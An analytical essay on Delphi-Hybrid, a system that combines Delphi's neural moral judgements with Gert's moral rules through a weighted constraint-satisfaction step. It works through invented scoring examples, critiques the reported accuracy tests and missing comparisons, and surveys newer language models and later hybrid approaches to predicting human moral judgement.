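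Suppose a node with weight *w*ᵢ conflicts with *k* of the other nodes that the system is keeping. Dropping it loses *w*ᵢ points and gains one point per conflict, whatever the weights of the other nodes, so the score rises only if *k* is greater than *w*ᵢ. The minimum is four conflicts for Delphi's label of the full event and two for a rule.

The formula discourages contradictions but does not forbid them. For example, Delphi says torturing a cat is "okay" if others don't see it but "cruel" if done in secret. If the graph held only these two nodes, linked as paraphrases, keeping both would score 3 + 3 = 6 and dropping either would score 3 + 1 = 4. The system would keep both contradictory answers, and the vote would be tied. In a full graph, Delphi's label for "torturing a cat" and a rule about causing pain would probably break the tie.

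After the selection, Delphi-Hybrid takes a majority vote among the remaining nodes. Jiang and colleagues mention no weights at this stage, so each node gets one vote in the examples below.

### An invented example: genocide that creates jobs

The numbers in this example are invented, but the weights are the published ones. Suppose Delphi answers "okay" to "performing genocide if it creates jobs", and count this as a positive label. The other nodes are:

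- a paraphrase that Delphi labels negative (weight 3);
- the main event, "performing genocide", also negative (weight 1);
- two rules that return negative (weight 1 each);
- the secondary event, "creates jobs", which Delphi labels positive (weight 1).

Suppose also that "okay" conflicts with all four negative nodes and that "creates jobs" conflicts with nothing, since creating jobs is good in itself.

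Keeping all six nodes scores 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10. Dropping Delphi's answer, "okay", loses 3 points but gains 4 by resolving four conflicts, which raises the score to 11, the highest possible. The system therefore drops that answer, and the remaining nodes vote four to one for negative. A plain vote of all six nodes would also have been negative, by four to two.

Two variations show when the optimisation makes a difference. The first removes the paraphrase, and the second keeps it but adds two more positive nodes of weight 1 that have no conflicts.

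| Nodes | Score if all stay | Score without "okay" | Plain vote (negative to positive) | Result after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 11 | 4 to 2 | Negative, 4 to 1 |
| No paraphrase | 7 | 7 | 3 to 2 | Depends on how the solver breaks the tie |
| Paraphrase and two more positive nodes | 12 | 13 | 4 to 4 | Negative, 4 to 3 |

With the two extra positive nodes, the optimisation does useful work. The plain vote is tied, and removing "okay" leaves a negative majority.

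Without the paraphrase, the optimisation could make the judgement worse. Keeping everything scores 7, and so does dropping "okay". Dropping the main event or either rule also leaves the score at 7, because it loses one point but gains one by resolving a conflict. A solver could drop all three and still get the best possible score. Only "okay" and "creates jobs" would then remain, and the system would approve of genocide even though the plain vote was negative.

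The article gives no rule for choosing between selections with equal scores. Ties could be common with these weights, because any rule with exactly one conflict is worth the same whether the system keeps it or drops it. A tie does not always change the verdict, and is less likely to when many of the graph's nodes are on one side. The team's graph for "mass genocide for greater good" has eleven nodes. Delphi labels the event neutral and "achieve a greater good" positive, but the other nine labels are negative, so a plain vote is enough here too.

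Six of those nine negative labels come from rules, two each for "do not kill", "moral valency" and "moral impartiality". The verdict can therefore depend on how many versions of each rule the team writes. The vote also does not depend on how serious a wrong is. Nodes for genocide and for running a blender at 3 am both have the value −1. The system can reject genocide that creates jobs because enough labels are negative, but it never directly compares the harm of genocide with the benefit of the jobs.

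### What users can inspect and change

Jiang and colleagues present the graph as a way to make Delphi's judgements easier to understand and control. A user can see each label and its source (Delphi or a rule), which labels conflict, and which ones the optimisation dropped. In the bear example, the graph shows that Delphi's answer changed with the wording and that one of the rules about killing allowed an exception. Someone who doesn't need a single verdict can use the graph itself as the output.

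This is an advantage over a bare "it's wrong", but the graph doesn't explain the labels themselves. It can show that Delphi labelled "shooting a bear" negative, but not why. COMET and GPT-3 are neural networks too, so a user can read their output but cannot readily trace how they produced it. *Humanistic, Pluralistic, and Coevolutionary AI Safety and Alignment*, a later research statement by lead author Jiang, repeats that Delphi-Hybrid improves interpretability and controllability. The 2025 article supports this claim with an example graph and a description of the design, but it reports no experiment in which people used the graph to find or correct errors.

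Users can also correct a rule that misfires, rewrite the rules to suit their own moral views, or adjust the weights. Changing a weight has a limited effect, however. If a user raises a rule's weight from 1 to 3, the system won't drop the rule unless it has at least four conflicts, but the rule still has only one vote at the end. To give a principle more votes, the user would have to add more versions of it.

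The team set the weights itself, choosing those that worked best on development data. The principles come from a philosopher, but how much they influence the verdict depends partly on this tuning. The system also never revises a principle, whereas in reflective equilibrium firm judgements can change the principle itself. If the optimisation drops "do not kill" in one case, the rule returns unchanged in the next.

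Jiang and colleagues used Gert's list of rules to demonstrate that the method can work, and they state that this does not endorse his theory or any other moral framework. Any system with top-down rules needs a particular set, but other sets could replace Gert's. The researchers note that no theory claims to list every rule and consideration behind people's moral judgements. Gert's list also suits a project about people's actual judgements, because he set out to describe a morality that people already use.

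Delphi-Hybrid applies Gert's rules to each event it judges, whether or not the team endorses his theory, so the choice of rules still has moral consequences. Stratton-Lake compares Gert with W. D. Ross, a British philosopher also known for describing common-sense morality. Gert treats helping others as an ideal, while Ross treats it as a requirement. Stratton-Lake thinks Ross's view sometimes fits common sense better, for example when a person could help someone with little or no sacrifice and does not. A system using rules based on Ross could therefore label some failures to help as negative that Gert's rules would leave neutral.

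## What the tests of Delphi-Hybrid showed

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi-Hybrid with Delphi on two sets of events. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher on difficult queries from the public demo but 2.0% lower on a sample of Norm Bank.

### The two test sets

The team built an adversarial test set, one meant to make a model fail, from queries that visitors had typed into the demo. They chose events that were strongly morally charged and difficult for Delphi. Five annotators judged each event, and the majority's label counted as correct. The team calculated separate scores for the events on which all five agreed and those on which they differed.

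The score counts positive and neutral judgments as the same class. It therefore improves when the hybrid changes "mass genocide for greater good" from neutral to negative, but stays the same when the hybrid changes a judgment from positive to neutral.

The two changes are probably in percentage points, although the article does not specify this. The team writes that Delphi beat GPT-3 by 16.1% on the 259 hand-written situations, which is the difference in points between 88.7% and 72.6%. The team adds the word "relative" when it reports proportional changes on the ETHICS benchmark.

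The text also gives a single figure for the adversarial set and leaves the breakdown to a table. The breakdown matters because events that split the annotators test something different from events on which they were unanimous. If three annotators call an act wrong and two call it acceptable, a system that answers "acceptable" fails, although two of the five annotators agree with it. A single different annotator could reverse the majority in such cases, yet Jiang and colleagues defend accuracy as a solid basis for finding the model that best reflects average judgement, especially when cases are ambiguous. A gain on the unanimous events would be better evidence that the hybrid removes plain mistakes such as approving of genocide.

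### How much the gain means

The 3.7 points are a net figure. When two systems give different labels in a two-way test, exactly one of them is right, so the hybrid must have corrected 37 more labels per thousand events than it spoiled. If, for example, it corrected 90 and spoiled 53, the test would need about 400 events for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The article reports significance tests for Delphi's main results and for Delphi+, but its text gives none for the hybrid.

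The choice of queries also favoured the hybrid. The team chose queries that were difficult for Delphi, which gives an advantage to any system that sometimes departs from Delphi's answers. If the set had contained only Delphi's errors, Delphi would have scored zero and a coin toss would have scored 50%. The actual bias is milder because the set was not limited to queries Delphi got wrong. The Norm Bank sample has the opposite bias because Delphi was trained on items of the same kind, so the hybrid could be expected to lose some accuracy there.

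Testing on hard queries is reasonable, since the team built the hybrid to fix errors of this sort. But neither set measures how well the hybrid would do on ordinary queries. That would require a random sample of queries from the demo. If the two changes held elsewhere, the hybrid would do better overall only when more than about 35% of queries were as hard as the adversarial ones (3.7 × 0.35 ≈ 2.0 × 0.65).

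That calculation counts all errors equally, as the accuracy score does. Someone might accept several wrong labels on table manners to avoid one approval of genocide. A score that weighted errors by seriousness could favour the hybrid much more strongly, or show that most of its corrections were trivial.

Jiang and colleagues call the loss minimal and the gain "relatively sizeable", and argue that making a system easier to interpret often means giving up accuracy. This is fair up to a point, but the two numbers are not far apart. A later research statement by Jiang mentions the 3.7% gain but not the loss.

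Tuning the weights and keywords on development events is normal practice as long as the test events are separate. The article does not give the source of the development events. If they were also demo queries, the settings may work better on such queries than on others.

### Comparisons that are missing

The team compared the complete hybrid only with Delphi, which makes it hard to tell which component produced the gain. The article itself reports none of these comparisons:

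| Missing comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A plain majority vote of all the nodes | Whether the MAX-SAT step improves on simply counting labels |
| A vote of Delphi's labels alone, without the rules | Whether Gert's principles add anything to rewording and splitting the event |
| The rules alone, without Delphi | How accurate the rules are, and how much they depend on Delphi |
| The hybrid without COMET's inferences | Whether the inferences help the rules more than they mislead them |
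| Delphi+ on the same events | Whether written rules work better than extra training data |

The comparison with Delphi+ is especially relevant because Delphi+ may have supplied the hybrid's labels. If it did, its extra training could explain part of the gain. The article gives "mass genocide for greater good" as an example of the queries behind Delphi+ and uses the same event to illustrate the hybrid's constraint graph. In that graph, the neural model labels the full event neutral, which is weak evidence that the team used the original Delphi instead.

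The tests also include no direct measure of consistency, although the team presents greater consistency as one of the hybrid's benefits. A direct test would take many groups of sentences with the same meaning and count how often the system gives every sentence in a group the same label.

Accuracy can't substitute for this, because the hybrid builds a separate graph for each query. Torturing a cat "in secret" and torturing a cat "if others don't see it" would each get a graph, and the hybrid never compares the two verdicts. The drumming example is harder still, because practising at 12:15 pm and at 12:30 pm are different events, so neither should appear as a paraphrase in the other's graph. The two cat graphs would share some nodes, such as Delphi's label for "torturing a cat", so their verdicts should agree more often than Delphi's own answers do, but only a test could show how much more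 often.

A system that labelled everything "bad" would never contradict itself, so tests also need to check that a system's answer changes when the correct label does. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* ran such a test on models trained on Moral Stories, which is also one of Norm Bank's sources. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to as low as 51% after edits that changed the correct label, some of them only three to five words long.

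Other researchers could run many of these tests. Jiang and colleagues have published the hybrid's code, including the scripts that prepare its test data, and invite researchers to ask for access to the Delphi models.

### Errors the extra steps can add

Each step the hybrid adds to Delphi can also go wrong. The parser may split a sentence at "for", so "apologising for cheating on a test" could become "apologising" and "cheating on a test". Delphi would probably label the second part negative, and a rule about cheating could do the same. Both labels would be right about cheating, but they would count against the apology.

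Splitting also gives up some of Delphi's main strength, judging an action together with its circumstances. This may help explain the loss on Norm Bank, where many items combine an action with a situation. The article does not break the loss down by cause.

COMET can make wrong inferences about an event that Delphi labels correctly. For example, Delphi labels "hitting the hay", an idiom for going to bed, as good. If COMET inferred from the literal words that someone gets hurt, the rule about pain could return negative. The rules all use the same keyword counts, so one bad inference may produce several wrong labels, which the final vote would count as separate evidence.

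The keyword counts can mislead even when COMET's inferences are right. For "stopping a man from killing his neighbour", sensible inferences would mention killing. The count records that killing came up, but not who would have done it or that someone prevented it. A user could spot a mistake like this in the graph, but a program that used only the final label would miss it.

### Newer language models

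The original Delphi beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Norm Bank in a comparison that did not include the hybrid. Jiang and colleagues concluded from this that general training and alignment do not enable a language model to fully predict human moral judgements. This was reasonable in 2023, but the comparison is weak evidence about current models. Part of the gap also arose because Delphi had learned Norm Bank's labelling conventions in training, while GPT-4 had to infer them.

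Scores for newer models on Norm Bank are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from related tests. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on short moral scenarios. The models had to judge each scenario, pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons and say what else they would need to know. Almost 600 people compared pairs of answers but were not asked to give their own verdicts. On 12 published scenarios, some of them from Moral Stories, no model did significantly worse than members of the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

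The result changed with 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model were significantly worse than the public at finding what mattered. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models, because the researchers selected the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that the raters couldn't recognise expert reasoning.

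Kilov and colleagues also criticise Delphi for predicting verdicts without demonstrating moral reasoning. They compare it to a program that predicts how people answer mathematics questions and so reproduces their mistakes. Delphi-Hybrid partly addresses this criticism by showing its intermediate judgements. But its test scored only the final label, so a correct verdict reached through bad inferences counted as a success.

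Newer models have also had trouble with wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment with 30 moral scenarios, each presented in its original wording and with a few words changed. The researchers collected ratings from 374 people in the United States and from four models, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

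The rewording changed the meaning of the scenarios, but the models' ratings changed too little. People rated campaigning for the release of prisoners at 2.6 when the prisoners were wrongfully convicted and −1.35 when they were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions at 3.86 and 3.81. Across all the scenarios, people's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Llama 3.1 came closer to people, at 1.18, as did CENTAUR, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data from psychology experiments, at 1.25.

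This resembles Delphi's failure to distinguish a blender at 3 am from one at 3 pm. The cat error was the opposite, because Delphi's answer changed although the meaning hardly did. The experiment therefore does not show whether newer models contradict themselves when someone paraphrases a question. Delphi adjusted well to changes in meaning in the team's own 259 situations. When added context shifted people's judgement, Delphi's always moved in the same direction, and it matched the size of the shift 74.5% of the time. However, nobody appears to have tested Delphi on the 30 scenarios, and the four models that were tested on them are now well behind the best.

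Better models may not be better at predicting people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study which found that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that the effect grew with each generation of models. The finding is not specific to moral judgement, but it suggests that a model trained to report what people think could still be useful.

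### Reception and later hybrids

Little seems to have been built directly on Delphi-Hybrid. Later papers mostly cite Delphi as a bottom-up model, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does in its account of research on moral judgement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) sorts earlier work into bottom-up, top-down and hybrid methods and also puts Delphi in the bottom-up group. Its example of a hybrid is Resource-Rational Contractualism, which combines moral ideals with quick rules of thumb and accepts some loss of accuracy to save computation.

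Jiang's later work went in other directions, including Kaleido, a model that lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an action and labels each as supporting or opposing it. Kaleido presents the competing considerations separately instead of reducing them to one verdict as Delphi-Hybrid does.

*Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* combines neural networks with explicit moral reasoning in a different order. A language model first extracts the morally relevant features of a situation, and a separate, interpretable model of human thinking then uses them to predict people's judgement. The method raised accuracy by 18 percentage points over the previous best on MoralExceptQA, a test of when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. This gain can't be compared directly with Delphi-Hybrid's 3.7, because the tests and the starting points differ. But the design avoids one of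 the hybrid's problems, because the neural network supplies only the features and gives no verdict that could conflict with the explicit model's.

Another weakness of Delphi-Hybrid is that its exceptions are written by hand. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) instead tries to learn from human judgements how context changes the force of a rule. Its scenarios cover killing, breaking the law and deceiving, which are all on Gert's list. The researchers chose ambiguous cases, in which the right answer depends on the details.

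Elizaveta Tennant, a researcher at University College London and Google DeepMind, proposed a framework for "hybrid morality" in a talk at a machine ethics workshop in January 2026. In *Between Rules and Reasoning*, Tennant argues that neither learning from data nor formal logic has succeeded alone. The framework pairs formal descriptions of moral goals with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. The model is meant to internalise the goals during training, whereas Delphi-Hybrid leaves the neural network unchanged and applies its rules afterwards. The published abstract gives no test results.
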